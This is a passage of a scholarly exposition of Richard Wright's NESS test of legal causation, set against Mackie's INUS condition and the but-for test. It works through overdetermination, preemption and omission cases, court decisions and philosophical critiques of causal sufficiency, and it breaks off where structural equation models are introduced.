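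The third clause excludes irrelevant conditions, such as a pink ribbon in the hair of the person who negligently started a fire. Wright's earlier definitions required only a "necessary element of a sufficient set". He had always meant the stricter requirement, but he changed the wording after Fumerton and Kress (2001) raised technical objections to it in *Causation and the Law*.

These clauses are close to the three-clause version of Mackie's theory, but Mackie used the idea to describe a factor's place in a regularity and kept the but-for relation for claims about particular events. Wright applies the requirement, which is weaker than but-for, directly to particular events. Each of the merged fires in *Kingston* therefore counts as a cause, because it completes a sufficient set that leaves out the other fire.

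Unlike Mackie's INUS condition, the NESS test does not require that a cause be insufficient by itself or that its set of conditions be unnecessary, so it does not need Mackie's qualifier "at least". It also relies on causal laws that already have a direction. Wright explains that "antecedent" refers to the "if" part of a causal law, not to an earlier time. No causal law runs from a house fire to a short circuit, so the fire is not a candidate cause of the short circuit.

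Wright distinguishes three strengths of necessity and three of sufficiency:

| Strength | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | E never happens without C | C produces E all by itself |
| Strong | E would not have happened on this occasion without C | C completes a set of actual conditions that is sufficient for E |
| Weak | some actual set is sufficient for E only because it includes C | C belongs to a sufficient set, which may not need it |

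Strong necessity is the but-for relation, and weak necessity, which is the same as strong sufficiency, is the NESS relation. Strict necessity would exclude nearly every cause, because an effect such as a house fire can come about in many ways. Weak sufficiency would count irrelevant factors, such as the pink ribbon, as causes.

Strong and weak necessity agree in most cases that come to court. If only one set of conditions was sufficient for the injury, and no other set would have become sufficient in its absence, then every condition necessary for that set's sufficiency was also necessary for the injury. The two also agree about a condition that belongs to every competing set, such as the oxygen that both fires in *Kingston* required. Wright therefore tells courts to begin with the but-for test and to stop if the defendant's conduct passes it, although a condition that fails the test may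 still be a cause.

### Seven polluters

Many courts supplement the but-for test by also asking whether the defendant's conduct was sufficient without the competing cause. This deals with the merged fires, but not with an example from Wright's 1985 article in which seven defendants each discharge one unit of pollution, and five units are necessary and sufficient for the injury (summarised in adambrown.info's *wright causation in tort law*).

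No defendant is a but-for cause, because removing one unit leaves six, which is still enough to ruin the river. No defendant's unit is sufficient on its own either, because one unit is harmless. If these were the only ways to be a cause, none of the seven defendants would count as a cause of the damage, even though they ruined the river together.

To apply the NESS test to the first defendant, take that defendant's unit together with any four of the others:

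1. All five discharges happened.
2. Together they are sufficient for the injury.
3. The four without the first defendant's are not.

The first defendant is therefore a cause. The seven polluters form 21 possible sets of five, and each polluter belongs to 15 of them, since there are 15 ways to choose the other four from the remaining six. The test requires only one such set. No polluter would pass the test if we had to include all seven discharges, because a set of six or seven is still sufficient without any one of its members.

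Some critics object that choosing five of the discharges means pretending the other two did not happen. Wright and Puppe reply that we leave the other two out of the description without supposing them absent. We must still check that they did not stop the chosen five from doing harm. Two more units of sewage would not prevent the harm, but two units of something that neutralised sewage might. Strevens's defence of Mackie relied on the same distinction between deleting a condition from a list and imagining the world without it.

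The example resembles a real case, *Warren v. Parkhurst* (1904), in which twenty-six mill owners discharged sewage into a creek upstream of the plaintiff's land. The New York court called each owner's share "merely nominal" but found that the combined stench had made the property useless. It concluded that "No one defendant caused that injury. All of the defendants did cause it." Mackie similarly counted overdetermining events as a cause only when taken together.

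Wright's test gives the less mysterious result that each owner contributed. The court never established how many discharges would have been enough, but the test does not require that number. If it took N discharges, each owner's discharge completed a sufficient set with N − 1 of the others. The same reasoning applies when three people vote for a harmful decision that needed only two votes. Each voter could truthfully say that the motion would have passed anyway, but each vote was enough to pass it when combined with one of the others.

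### Unequal shares

Now suppose that there are only two polluters. A large company discharges five units and a small one discharges two, and five units are still enough. The large company passes every test, since its discharge was sufficient alone and the small company's two units would have caused no harm without it. The small company seems to fail, because its discharge is not sufficient alone and any set that includes all of the large company's discharge is already sufficient without it.

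Wright's solution is to describe the large discharge less fully, but still truly, by saying that the large company discharged *at least three* units. That fact and the small company's two units together guarantee that at least five units entered the river, while that fact alone guarantees only three. The small company's discharge is therefore necessary for the sufficiency of a set of actual conditions, which makes it a cause.

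Wright has a good argument for this. If five of the seven equal polluters, each of which was a cause, merged into one company, the same seven units would still enter the river. It would be strange if the merger meant that the other two polluters were no longer causes of the damage. Wright holds that who supplied which units cannot matter to causation.

Puppe disagrees, even in the article they wrote together. She applies the test to each actual condition as a whole. The large company's discharge satisfied the causal law by itself, so the small company's was not necessary to satisfy it. On her view, "at least" belongs in the law, which covers any discharge of at least five units, but it does not allow us to divide one polluter's discharge to make room for another's. This keeps the test closer to its original wording, but makes the verdict depend on how the pollution happens to be divided among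 owners.

Under Wright's solution, almost any contribution counts as a cause. If the small company had spilled only a thousandth of a unit, its spill would still count, because we could combine it with the fact that the large company discharged at least 4.999 units. By the same reasoning, someone who empties a glass of water into a flooding river helps to cause the flood.

Wright accepts that trivial contributions can be causes, and his proposed rule for American courts covers any causally relevant part of what happened, "no matter how minimal". He argues that if a contribution is trivial beside the others, a court should refuse liability because imposing it would be unfair, not because the contribution had no effect. The American Law Institute's current summary of the law has a separate rule for such contributions.

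The reply is consistent, but it makes the outcome depend largely on a judgement about what is trivial rather than on the causal test. How much this matters depends on what the causal requirement is for. West, in *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, argues that it exists mainly to limit liability by clearly separating those who can be sued from those who cannot. A test that the glass of water passes does little to separate them, although West concludes that the NESS test limits liability well enough.

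In practice, a court may not know how much each defendant contributed. In *Corey v. Havener* (1902), two motorcyclists roared past a horse-drawn wagon, one on each side, and the horse bolted. Nobody proved that either motorcycle was loud enough on its own to frighten the horse, or that both were needed. The Massachusetts court held both riders liable because each had contributed.

To reach this result, Wright later proposed a simpler way of using the test. We ask what is necessary only when stating the causal law, which might say that a sufficiently loud noise close to a horse makes it bolt. Any actual condition that helped to satisfy the law is then a cause, even if there was more noise than the law required. This seems right about the motorcycles, but it is a different test, because the noise of one motorcycle no longer has to be necessary for the sufficiency of any set of actual conditions.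 The important question becomes what counts as helping to satisfy a law. Puppe still applies the necessity requirement to the actual conditions.

### The poisoned tea

The extra polluters reinforced one another, whereas in preemption a competing condition never takes effect. A good test has to distinguish these situations. In Wright's example of preemption, Bob puts a deadly poison with no antidote into Mary's tea, which she is certain to drink within minutes. Before she does, Dave shoots her dead.

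Dave's shot is not a but-for cause of her death, because without it the poison would have killed her. The NESS test asks which set of conditions was complete:

- Death by shooting requires that Mary be alive, that someone fire at her and that the bullet enter a vital organ. All of this happened, and the set needs the shot.
- Death by poisoning requires poison in the tea, no antidote, Mary's drinking the tea, and the poison's remaining in her body for long enough while she is still alive. She never drank it.

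Dave therefore caused her death and Bob did not.

The last requirement, that the victim be alive while the poison acts, matters more in a variant that Wright and Puppe discuss. The victim drinks a fatal dose of poison, which makes it certain that she will be dead within hours, but someone cuts off her head while the poison is still working through her body. If sufficiency meant only that the conditions and the laws of nature guarantee the result, the poisoning would be sufficient and the poisoner would be a cause. Wright answers that the causal law about poison includes the condition that the victim remain alive long enough, and that this condition was not met. Fumerton and Kress object that this relies on a special, causal kind of sufficiency, which may make the test circular.

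Defenders of the but-for test have their own answer, which is to describe the injury more precisely. Mary would have died anyway, but without the shot she would not have died *at that moment*. Wright has three replies:

1. If we may add details to the injury whenever we like, we can make anything a cause. Mary's pink suspenders were necessary for her death *while wearing pink suspenders*.
2. The poison might have been due to kill her at exactly the moment when the bullet did. The shot would then not be a but-for cause even of her death at that moment, though it still killed her.
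3. The injury that the law cares about is death. Its timing matters later, when a court calculates lost income.

Friedrich Toepel, a German defender of the but-for test, includes the time of death in the description of the harm because killing someone shortens a life. He does not add other details to rescue the test in cases of symmetric overdetermination. He accepts that neither of the two conditions is individually a cause in such cases, and suggests that closer inspection may always show that one of them acted first. That could be true of two bullets, but it is much less plausible when two doses of poison mix in the cup before the victim drinks, since neither then acts before the other.

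The legal scholar Jane Stapleton proposed a more flexible version, the targeted but-for test. We imagine removing the actual factors one at a time, in any order. A factor played a role if, at some stage, the outcome could still have occurred before we removed that factor but not after. This handles two hunters who shoot the same person at once, because after we remove one shot, the other makes a difference. But it also makes Bob a cause of Mary's death, because if we remove Dave's shot she still dies of poison, and if we then remove the poison she lives.

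Stapleton added a rule against removing a factor that had completely preempted the one under examination. Wright replied that to apply this rule we would already have to know that the shot preempted the poison, which the test was supposed to establish. This is a fair criticism, though Fumerton and Kress make a similar one of Wright.

The disagreement also concerns what counts as causing a death. In a well-known example, one enemy poisons a desert traveller's water, a second enemy, unaware of the poison, empties the keg, and the traveller dies of thirst. Wright says that only the second enemy caused the death, because nobody drank the poison. Stapleton argued that the first enemy had already doomed the traveller. Wright agrees that the law could make people pay for ruining someone's prospects of survival, but denies that ruining those prospects is the same as causing the death that follows.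 Stapleton herself accepts that if someone gives a victim a terminal disease and the victim is then shot dead, few people would blame the person who gave the disease for the death.

### The unrepaired brakes

The hardest cases for the NESS test involve two failures to act. In *Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams* (1928), a company rented out a car without discovering or repairing its bad brakes, and the driver negligently failed to apply them and hit a pedestrian. Neither omission was a but-for cause, because the driver would not have used repaired brakes and the unrepaired brakes would not have worked if he had pressed the pedal. But the accident would not have happened if the company had repaired the brakes and the driver had applied them.

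The Alabama court held that the company's failure was not a cause. Courts have decided many similar cases the same way. In one, a hotel had no fire escape, but the guest who died never looked for one. In another, a driver did not signal before turning, but the driver coming the other way was not looking. West cites a British example, *McWilliams v. Sir William Arrol* (1962), in which a steel erector fell to his death after his employer failed to supply a safety belt that he would not have worn. Under the but-for test, the employer's failure was not a cause of the death, but neither was the man's unwillingness to wear a belt, since he had no belt to wear.

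In 1985 Wright tried to explain the brakes case with the NESS test. The driver's failure to brake, the car's speed and direction, and the pedestrian's position were together sufficient for the collision whether or not the brakes worked, so that set does not need the company's omission. Wright argued that bad brakes have an effect only when somebody tries to use them.

The legal scholar David Fischer pointed out that the argument works just as well in reverse. The bad brakes, together with the same speed, direction and position, were sufficient for the collision whether or not the driver pressed the pedal. Pressing a pedal has an effect only when the brakes work. Fischer concluded that no test of causation settles these cases and that courts decide them on policy grounds. He considered whether people blame whoever failed to act last, but rejected this explanation because some courts had allowed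 juries to find that an earlier omission was a cause.

Wright conceded that his explanation had been too brief and seemed reversible. His 2001 reply relies on the order of the steps by which a safeguard works, not the order in which the omissions happened. Braking begins when the driver presses the pedal, and the condition of the brakes matters only after that. The driver never pressed the pedal, so the first step did not occur and the defect had no effect.

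Wright contrasts this with an example from Hart and Honoré. Two switches must both be off to prevent a fire, and two people each fail to turn off the switch they were responsible for. Neither switch depends on the other, so there is no first step at which the process failed, and both omissions are causes. Most people would probably agree with both verdicts, but Fischer's theory does not explain why they should differ.

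The difficulty is that the three clauses of the NESS test don't include the order of steps. Wright's later work adds it explicitly. The 2022 article says that when a process succeeds, we should ask whether all its conditions were present, but when a preventive process fails, we should look for the point at which it irretrievably failed. Wright and Puppe agree that only the conditions that *first* irrevocably guaranteed the failure caused it.

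It is not obvious what this implies about the brakes. By the time the driver should have pressed the pedal, nobody could have repaired the moving car, so even before the driver did anything wrong, the defect seems to have guaranteed that the car would not stop. We can preserve the Alabama court's verdict only if "first" refers to the order of steps in braking. Even then, one could ask why the driver's failure should count as the first step rather than the company's, since the car needed working brakes before anyone could use them.

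### Restatements, courts and juries

American courts often follow the *Restatements* of the American Law Institute, which summarise the common law as a series of rules. The second *Restatement of Torts* (1965) used the but-for test, with an exception for two forces that are "actively operating" and each sufficient for the harm. Wright uses an example to show that this exception is too narrow. A chain can hold 200 pounds until Bob carelessly lets a link rust, which reduces the limit to 150. Carol then carelessly loads the chain with 220 pounds, and it breaks at the rusty link.

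The chain would still have broken under 220 pounds without the rust, and the rusty chain would have broken under 200 pounds without the excess 20. Neither piece of carelessness is therefore a but-for cause, and the exception doesn't apply because rust is a passive condition, not an active force. Both are causes under the NESS test. The rust is necessary to the sufficiency of a set that includes a load of at least 200 pounds, and the excess weight is necessary to the sufficiency of a set that includes a chain that can hold at most 200 pounds.

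The third *Restatement* (2010) supports the NESS test, but mostly in its comments. Under the rule in section 27, each of several acts is a cause if, in the absence of the others, it would have been a but-for cause of the harm "at the same time". Read literally, this is a modified but-for test, and its results differ from those of the NESS test. If the poison in Mary's tea was due to kill her at the moment when the bullet did, Bob counts as a cause of her death. And if we remove six of the seven polluters, the seventh does no harm and so does not count as a cause. To avoid such results, the comments confine the rule to cases in which both causes really operated. Wright and Puppe object that the comments provide no way to tell which cases those are.

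Courts have given the test a mixed reception. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, reports that academics generally accept it and that courts increasingly do so once they know about it. Wright is the test's main advocate, but some evidence supports his assessment. West found no sign that American judges used the test, but Wright and Puppe cite two federal appeals courts that accepted it, in 2009 and 2012, and a 2011 decision of the High Court of Australia. In the 2009 case, the court found that the facts did not satisfy the test.

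In 2014, the United States Supreme Court took different approaches to causation in two cases. In *Burrage v. United States*, it required but-for causation while leaving room for possible exceptions. In *Paroline v. United States*, it had to decide what one offender owed a victim when a great many people had possessed images of her abuse. No single offender's conduct was necessary or sufficient for her losses, much as in the pollution example. The Court described the alternatives to the but-for test as a kind of legal fiction, but Wright and Puppe argue that it relied on weak necessity in finding that each offender was a cause.

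British courts have usually made exceptions to the but-for test without replacing it. In *Bonnington Castings v. Wardlaw* (1956), a worker contracted a lung disease from silica dust, and his employer was at fault for only some of the dust. The House of Lords ruled that it was enough for this dust to have "materially contributed" to the disease. West objects that the phrase is so vague that judges can apply it by intuition. The NESS test would give it some content, since courts could ask whether the dust the employer was at fault for, together with some of the other dust, completed an amount sufficient to cause the disease.

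The test is less useful when nobody knows how the harm came about. In *Fairchild v. Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), several employers had exposed a man to asbestos and he developed mesothelioma, a cancer. Scientists could not establish whose asbestos was responsible, or rule out that a single fibre had caused the disease. The House of Lords allowed the claim because each employer had increased the risk. The NESS test could not have identified the responsible employer, because we cannot tell which set of conditions was complete without knowing how the cancer began.

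Puppe believes cancer may be partly a matter of chance, and would count a condition as contributing to the disease if it raised the probability of getting it. Wright rejects this because it would count anyone who created a risk as a cause of the harm, whether or not the risk led to it.

The UK Supreme Court came closer to Wright's reasoning in *Financial Conduct Authority v. Arch* (2021), which concerned insurance claims by businesses that closed during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some policies covered losses from cases of disease within a certain distance of the premises. Insurers argued that the government would have closed the businesses anyway because of cases elsewhere. The court answered with an example in which twenty people push a bus over a cliff, although thirteen or fourteen would have been enough. No individual's push was necessary or sufficient, but the court thought it appropriate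 to call each person's involvement a cause. This example has the same structure as the pollution example. The court treated each case of COVID-19 in the same way and rejected the insurers' argument. But it was interpreting insurance contracts, so the decision does not replace the but-for test in negligence claims.

A court that accepts the test still has to explain it to a jury. Wright admits that jurors, and even most lawyers, could not be expected to apply it in full. Existing jury instructions on causation are also hard to understand. In an American study by Robert and Veda Charrow (1979), nearly a quarter of the people interviewed misunderstood "proximate cause", and some took it to mean an approximate or estimated cause. A quarter thought that a "legal cause" was the opposite of an illegal one.

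Wright suggests asking jurors up to three questions. Would the injury have happened without the defendant's conduct? If so, was the conduct enough to produce the injury independently of any competing cause, and did no other cause produce it first? If not, was the conduct still part of a complete account of how the injury came about? Only the third question covers the seven polluters, but it is also the vaguest, since it gives jurors little help in deciding what makes something "part" of such an account.

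## What "sufficient" has to mean

The definitions of the INUS condition and the NESS test both use the word "sufficient" without defining it. A juror deciding whether the defendant's conduct was part of a complete account of an injury also relies on this word, since an account is naturally taken to be complete when it lists conditions that were together sufficient for the injury. The meaning is usually clear enough, because everyone agrees that a short circuit next to dry timber is enough to start a fire. In cases of preemption, however, the verdict depends on what "sufficient" means.

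### Enough for death

Joseph Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, illustrates the problem with a version of Wright's story about poisoned tea. Paula poisons Victoria's tea, and Victoria drinks it and dies. The poisoning and the drinking together seem sufficient for her death, and the drinking alone is not, so the poisoning was a cause. Now suppose that Sharon shoots Victoria dead after she drinks the tea but before the poison takes effect. Paula still poisoned the tea and Victoria still drank it. If those two facts were sufficient for her death before, they are sufficient now, and the NESS test counts the poisoning as a cause of her death even though the bullet killed her.

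Wright's answer is that the set is missing a condition, since Victoria was no longer alive when the poison would have taken effect. Halpern agrees that this fact matters, but does not see how it helps the test:

1. Suppose that Paula poisoned the tea and Victoria drank it.
2. If Victoria is alive when the poison takes effect, it kills her.
3. If she is not alive by then, she is already dead.
4. Either way, Victoria dies.

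The missing condition makes a difference to how Victoria died, but not to whether she did. If "sufficient" just means that the conditions guarantee the effect, the set was sufficient without that condition.

Halpern also asks where the additions would stop. If some people are immune to the poison, we have to add that Victoria is not one of them, and if there is an antidote, we have to add that nobody gave it to her. Fumerton and Kress make a similar point about a switchman whose failure to pull a switch leads two trains to collide. His failure guarantees the collision only if nobody was watching him closely enough to step in, so the full set must include, for example, the fact that Bill Gates was not watching him. They do not think this is a serious problem, because courts have other ways of deciding which causes matter.

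The lack of a principle for choosing what goes on the list is a bigger problem than the list's length. Immunity and an earlier death would both stop the poison from killing Victoria, but only immunity would let her live. To guarantee that she dies, we must rule out immunity but not an earlier death. We would rule out an earlier death only because we want conditions under which *the poison* kills her. To choose those conditions, we seem to need to know already what it is for the poison to be the cause.

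### Where classical logic misleads

Halpern concludes that a definition of sufficiency needs causal models, and credits the computer scientist Judea Pearl with similar criticisms. Pearl developed the use of structural equations, each of which gives the value of one variable as a function of the variables that directly cause it. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers 2020) quotes a passage in which Pearl grants that researchers in many fields share the intuition behind the NESS test, but objects that "the language of logical necessity and sufficiency is inadequate" for expressing it. According to *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers 2021), Pearl thought causal models could make the intuition precise.

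It is easy to see why logic alone is inadequate. In classical logic, "if P, then Q" is equivalent to "if not Q, then not P", a step called contraposition. Let S be a short circuit, M the presence of flammable material beside it and F a fire, and suppose that S ∧ M → F is a law. Last night the material was there, but there was no short circuit and no fire. Then:

1. ¬F → ¬(S ∧ M), by contraposition.
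2. So ¬F ∧ M → ¬S.
3. ¬F and M both held, and M alone does not rule out a short circuit.

The absence of a fire is therefore a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the absence of a short circuit. An owner who finds that the house has not burned can correctly infer that there was no short circuit, but nobody thinks the absence of a fire prevented one. Baumgartner's reply to contraposition does not work here because it relied on comparing whole lists of alternative causes, and the NESS test requires only one sufficient set.

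The other difficulty is that we can rewrite a condition in an equivalent form and get a different verdict. In an example from Fumerton and Kress, N is everything that was sufficient for a fire in a basement, and B is the fact that the owner was wearing a blue shirt. Now replace N with two conditions, B and ¬B ∨ N:

1. Both are true, because B and N are true.
2. Together they are sufficient for the fire. Since B is true, ¬B ∨ N can be true only if N is.
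3. ¬B ∨ N is not sufficient by itself, because it would also be true if the owner had worn a red shirt and there had been no short circuit.

The shirt is now a necessary element of a sufficient set. But B ∧ (¬B ∨ N) is logically equivalent to B ∧ N, in which the shirt is redundant. The same construction works for any true fact, so by this test everything would be a cause of everything else.

Fumerton and Kress suggest requiring that the remaining conditions contain no part that is already sufficient for the effect. This excludes ¬B ∨ N, which contains N. Strevens has a version of the trick that is harder to exclude, because it rewrites only one member of the set. It replaces the short circuit S with B and ¬B ∨ S, and leaves M as it was. Neither S nor M is sufficient alone, so the requirement works only if we apply it to all the parts together. Even then, someone could invent a single word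 for ¬B ∨ S, and a rule about logical form would not exclude it. Baumgartner's theory faced the same problem with invented factors. In both cases we need a reason beyond logical form to count a short circuit, but not an invented state, as a genuine condition.

### Lawful and causal sufficiency

Fumerton and Kress distinguish five meanings of "sufficient". Three describe connections we can discover just by thinking. A book's being yellow and rectangular is *formally* sufficient for its being yellow, and being a bachelor is *analytically* sufficient for being unmarried, because of what "bachelor" means. A triangle's having equal angles is sufficient for its having equal sides, and they treat this as a necessary truth that doesn't depend on what the words mean. Drinking poison is not sufficient for death in any of these three ways, because we can learn only from experience that it kills.

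That leaves lawful and causal sufficiency. X is *lawfully sufficient* for Y if X and some laws of nature together entail Y, but neither does so alone. Fumerton and Kress do not define *causal* sufficiency, but they show by example how the two differ. If the sun is at 45 degrees, a flagpole is as tall as its shadow is long, so the shadow's length and the sun's angle are lawfully sufficient for the pole's height. They are not causally sufficient, because the shadow does not cause the pole to have that height. Similarly, if nothing burns without oxygen, a fire is lawfully sufficient for the presence of oxygen but does not cause it.

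Their case against the NESS test is a dilemma:

1. The sufficiency in the test is either lawful or causal.
2. If it is lawful, things that are not causes pass the test.
3. If it is causal, the test uses the idea of causation to explain causation.
4. So the test either gives wrong verdicts or fails to explain what causation is.

The shadow and the fire support the second premise, but one could exclude them by requiring a cause to come before its effect. Fumerton and Kress therefore rely mainly on an example of preemption that Wright had discussed. A bridge collapses and blocks a river, so a ship cannot get to port on time. A second bridge further up the river has also collapsed and would have stopped the ship if the first had not. Wright held that the second collapse was not a cause of the delay, because a fallen bridge delays a ship only if the ship reaches it.

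They reply that lawful sufficiency does not require the ship to reach the bridge. The channel ahead was blocked, there was no other route, and the laws of nature do not allow ships to pass through wreckage. These facts entail that the ship will not arrive on time, and the entailment fails if we leave out the second collapse. So the second collapse passes the test, even though it happened before the delay, because we can deduce an effect from a condition without a chain of events between them.

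The third premise matters more for Wright, who told Fumerton and Kress in 2000 that he had meant causal sufficiency all along. They point out that he had presented the test as an account of what causation is, in the tradition of Hume and Mill. Someone in that tradition can use laws to explain causation if the laws are only regularities. But if the laws must be causal, we need to know what makes them so. One answer is that they are generalisations about which events cause which. We would then have to understand causation before we could understand causal laws, so using those laws to explain causation would be circular, or, as they put it, "nearly tantamount to defining causation as causation".

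Another possible way out of the dilemma is to keep lawful sufficiency and add further requirements. *Causation*, a paper on PhilArchive, defines a cause as a necessary part of a lawfully sufficient condition, but adds that cause and effect must be lawfully independent of each other. It derives the direction of causation from the logical form of dynamic laws, which describe how things change over time. Such a definition might still be reductive. But direction alone would not rule out the collapse of the second bridge, which came before the delay but was not a cause of it.

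Fumerton and Kress also object that sufficiency may be too strong a requirement, because some causes do not guarantee their effects. In their example, Jones plants a bomb in your house that will go off when a radioactive element decays. The element has a half-life of a thousand years, but it happens to decay after five minutes. They argue that planting the bomb was not part of any sufficient condition, since nothing guaranteed the decay. The but-for test gives the right answer here, but it fails if a neighbour has also planted an ordinary bomb that would have gone off ten minutes later. Counting something as a cause if it passes either test would therefore not help, because in that case planting Jones's bomb passes neither.

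This example is less damaging than it looks, because the decay is itself an actual condition that preceded the explosion. The decay and the bomb's presence in the house were together sufficient for the damage, and the decay would have done no harm if the bomb had been somewhere else. Planting the bomb therefore passes the NESS test, with or without the neighbour's bomb. The objection is stronger for Mackie's second slot machine, where chance intervenes between the coin and the chocolate. The set is sufficient for the bar only if it includes the fact that the mechanism released one, and including that fact makes the coin redundant.

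### What makes a law causal

Wright replied to critics in *The NESS Account of Natural Causation* (2011), which makes the distinction between lawful and causal sufficiency central to the test. As Beckers quotes the definition, a causal law connects a set of abstract conditions, the antecedent, with a consequent. It has four features:

1. It is empirical, so logic and definitions cannot establish it.
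2. Whenever all the conditions in the antecedent hold, the consequent follows immediately, whatever else is the case.
3. The consequent would not follow from only some of those conditions.
4. The law has a direction. The fulfilment of the antecedent causes the consequent, and not the other way round.

A set of conditions is *causally sufficient* for an effect if it satisfies the whole antecedent of a causal law and the effect is an instance of the consequent. According to Beckers, we can derive an effect from a lawfully sufficient condition by any series of logical steps, but to derive it from a causally sufficient one, each step must be an instance of a causal law.

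The fourth feature excludes the flagpole's shadow. It also blocks contraposition, because a law that leads from short circuits to fires does not imply a law that leads from the absence of fires to the absence of short circuits. The third feature builds necessity into the law, because if an antecedent contains only what is needed, every condition in it is a necessary element. Wright's preferred version of the test therefore drops the separate requirement that the cause be necessary, much as his simpler version for the two motorcycles did.

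The third feature does not exclude the blue shirt, because no member of the rewritten set containing B, ¬B ∨ S and M is redundant. To exclude it, Wright and Puppe use Mill's view that the laws of nature are the fewest and simplest regularities that explain everything else. A law about shirts would add nothing to the law about short circuits, so it would not be one of them. This seems a good answer, though it means that we cannot tell whether a regularity is a causal law without comparing it with the rest.

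In the poisoned tea case, the generalisation "anyone who drinks this poison dies within hours" nearly fits the definition. It is empirical, it leads from cause to effect and none of its conditions is redundant. It also holds whatever else happens, since a drinker who is shot in the meantime is still dead within hours. But the second feature requires the effect to follow *immediately*, and death does not. We must therefore divide the process into shorter steps in which the body absorbs the poison, the poison reaches the organs and the organs fail. These steps need a living body, and Sharon's bullet stopped them before they were complete.

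This also shows what is wrong with using Halpern's proof to identify causes. Its second line describes what poison does to a living person. Its third line, that Victoria is already dead if she is not alive, is true by definition. The proof is valid, but it combines a causal process with a definition, so it does not follow any single route from the tea to the death.

According to Wright and Puppe, Mackie relied on the same idea in 1974 without noticing that it went beyond the but-for test. He said we can usually tell which of two competing conditions was the cause because we can fill in one causal story in detail, while the other "cannot be completed". Fumerton and Kress had also considered requiring a chain of events in which each link comes just before the next, but they doubted that anyone could say what joins the links without mentioning causation. Wright's definition does not remove that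 doubt, because its fourth feature uses the word "causes".

The definition suggests an answer to Halpern's question: the list of conditions stops when the antecedent of the law is complete. Nobody can state such a law in full for a death by poisoning, but Wright and Puppe, again following Mill, do not think we have to. In practice people use rough causal generalisations, each summarising many laws. Someone who says that the poison killed Victoria is claiming that the underlying laws were fully satisfied, without being able to list them. This is close to Mackie's view that people know only gappy regularities, except that Wright's laws have a causal direction built in.

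Pearl describes a structural equation as a law that specifies which value nature would give one variable for each combination of values of the others. He does not claim to define causation in non-causal terms. Beckers concludes that Wright and Pearl agree about the need for causal sufficiency, although Wright has said that he is "fundamentally opposed to counterfactual analyses" and doubts that structural equations can help.

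### Causal entailment

Strevens had already made a similar change to Mackie's theory in 2007. Mackie's sufficient conditions entail the effect. Strevens keeps the entailment but restricts the steps it can contain.

The first restriction is on the conditions themselves. Each must describe an event that influenced the effect, a causal law through which it did so, or a background condition that the law needed in order to operate. This excludes the Manchester hooters, whose sound never reaches London. But it doesn't exclude everything it should. In one of Strevens's examples, the grand vizier kills the sultan by poisoning his wine, and earlier that day a palace official had sneezed. The sneeze did have some influence on the death, because everything nearby has a slight gravitational effect on everything else. The trick with the blue shirt then makes it a cause:

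1. The official sneezed.
2. Either the official did not sneeze, or the vizier poisoned the wine.
3. So the vizier poisoned the wine.
4. So the sultan died.

Strevens therefore also restricts the steps. An entailment is a *causal entailment* if each of its steps corresponds to a link in the causal process that produced the effect. The step from the poisoned wine to the death corresponds to such a link, but the step that derives the poisoning from the sneeze does not, since no physical process led from the sneeze to the poisoning. A set of conditions is causally sufficient for an effect only if it causally entails the effect.

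The definition of sufficiency needs one more addition to handle the sultan's mother, who resolved to smash the jar if it was still intact in ten minutes. The conditions that make her resolution look like a cause fit two situations, one in which she breaks the jar and one in which the prince breaks it first. Strevens proposes that a set of conditions is causally sufficient only if its conditions help to produce the effect in *every* situation that fits them. Her resolution does nothing when the prince breaks the jar first, so the set is not causally sufficient.

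On a day when she does break the jar, we can still count her resolution as a cause, but only if we add to the set that nobody else broke the jar first. Wright's condition that Victoria was alive when the poison took effect serves the same purpose. Neither condition is needed to guarantee the outcome, but without it the description would also fit a situation in which something else produced the outcome.

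Wright puts the direction of causation into the laws, while Strevens assumes a network of causal influence that physics describes. Strevens mentions theories that might explain this network, such as Lewis's later account of causal influence, but does not commit to any of them. Fumerton and Kress's third premise is an objection to Wright only to the extent that he still wants to say what causation is. It is not an objection to Strevens's theory, because he never claimed to explain causation in non-causal terms.

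### Using a test that presupposes causal laws

If "sufficient" means causally sufficient, neither INUS conditions nor the NESS test can reduce causation to regularities. This is a loss, but rival accounts may do no better. Kistler (2024), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, surveys accounts based on laws, probabilities, powers, counterfactuals, interventions and processes, and concludes that none provides a complete reductive analysis. Some are still useful for distinguishing concepts such as total cause, contributing cause and actual cause.

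Wright and Puppe argue that the but-for test also depends on causal laws. To decide whether a crash would have happened if the driver had not been speeding, we have to suppose that he was driving more slowly and use what we know about cars and roads to work out what would have happened. This is a good reply to a court that rejects the NESS test as circular but accepts the but-for test. It is a weaker reply to Lewis, whose account of what would have happened also relies on laws, but those laws need not be causal.

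The circularity matters much less if the aim is only to find out what caused a particular event. Fumerton and Kress themselves accept that a test based on causal sufficiency is "still potentially valuable" for separating the factual part of a court's question from the part about blame. Strevens gives a more general reason. A list of every causal influence on the sultan's death would include the bystanders' gravity, which is of almost no interest. People want to know which influences made the difference between his dying and not dying. The INUS test identifies these by removing everything that the death did not require, so it is informative even to someone who already knows all the causal laws and all the influences.

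A court knows much less than that, but the test can help it too, if it can check the conditions in the causal law without first deciding what caused the injury. Suppose a toxicologist says that the poison takes an hour to stop a person's heart, and a witness says that Sharon fired ten minutes after Victoria drank the tea. Neither has said who killed Victoria, but from their evidence and some general knowledge of bullets and bodies, the court can conclude that the shooting completed its set of conditions and the poisoning did not. If the law about poison were instead that it kills anyone whom nothing else kills first, the court could not apply it without already knowing what killed Victoria. Wright and Puppe make a related complaint that phrases such as "substantial factor" and "material contribution" only restate the question the court has to answer.

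The test is less informative when people disagree about the laws or how to describe them. In the unrepaired brakes case, everyone knew how brakes work, but the test could not settle which step in braking comes first. In *Broken brakes and dreaming drivers*, Enno Fischer (2024) raises the same issue about formal definitions of causation, which can help courts only if someone can provide suitable models of the cases.

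Writing the laws as equations doesn't automatically give "sufficient" the right meaning either. Under the simplest definition Halpern considers, a set of values is sufficient if the effect always occurs in the causal model when we give the variables those values. By this definition, Paula's poisoning is sufficient for Victoria's death in the obvious model of the poisoned tea, even when Sharon shoots Victoria first.

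## The NESS test in structural equations

The simplest definition of sufficiency combines all of a model's equations, so it cannot distinguish death by poison from a death that happens before the poison works. Beckers avoids this by applying the NESS test to one equation at a time and chaining the results.

### Equations and interventions

Halpern explains structural equations with a forest fire. Let L be 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if it does not, M be 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match, and F be 1 if the forest burns. If either lightning or a match is enough, the equation for F is

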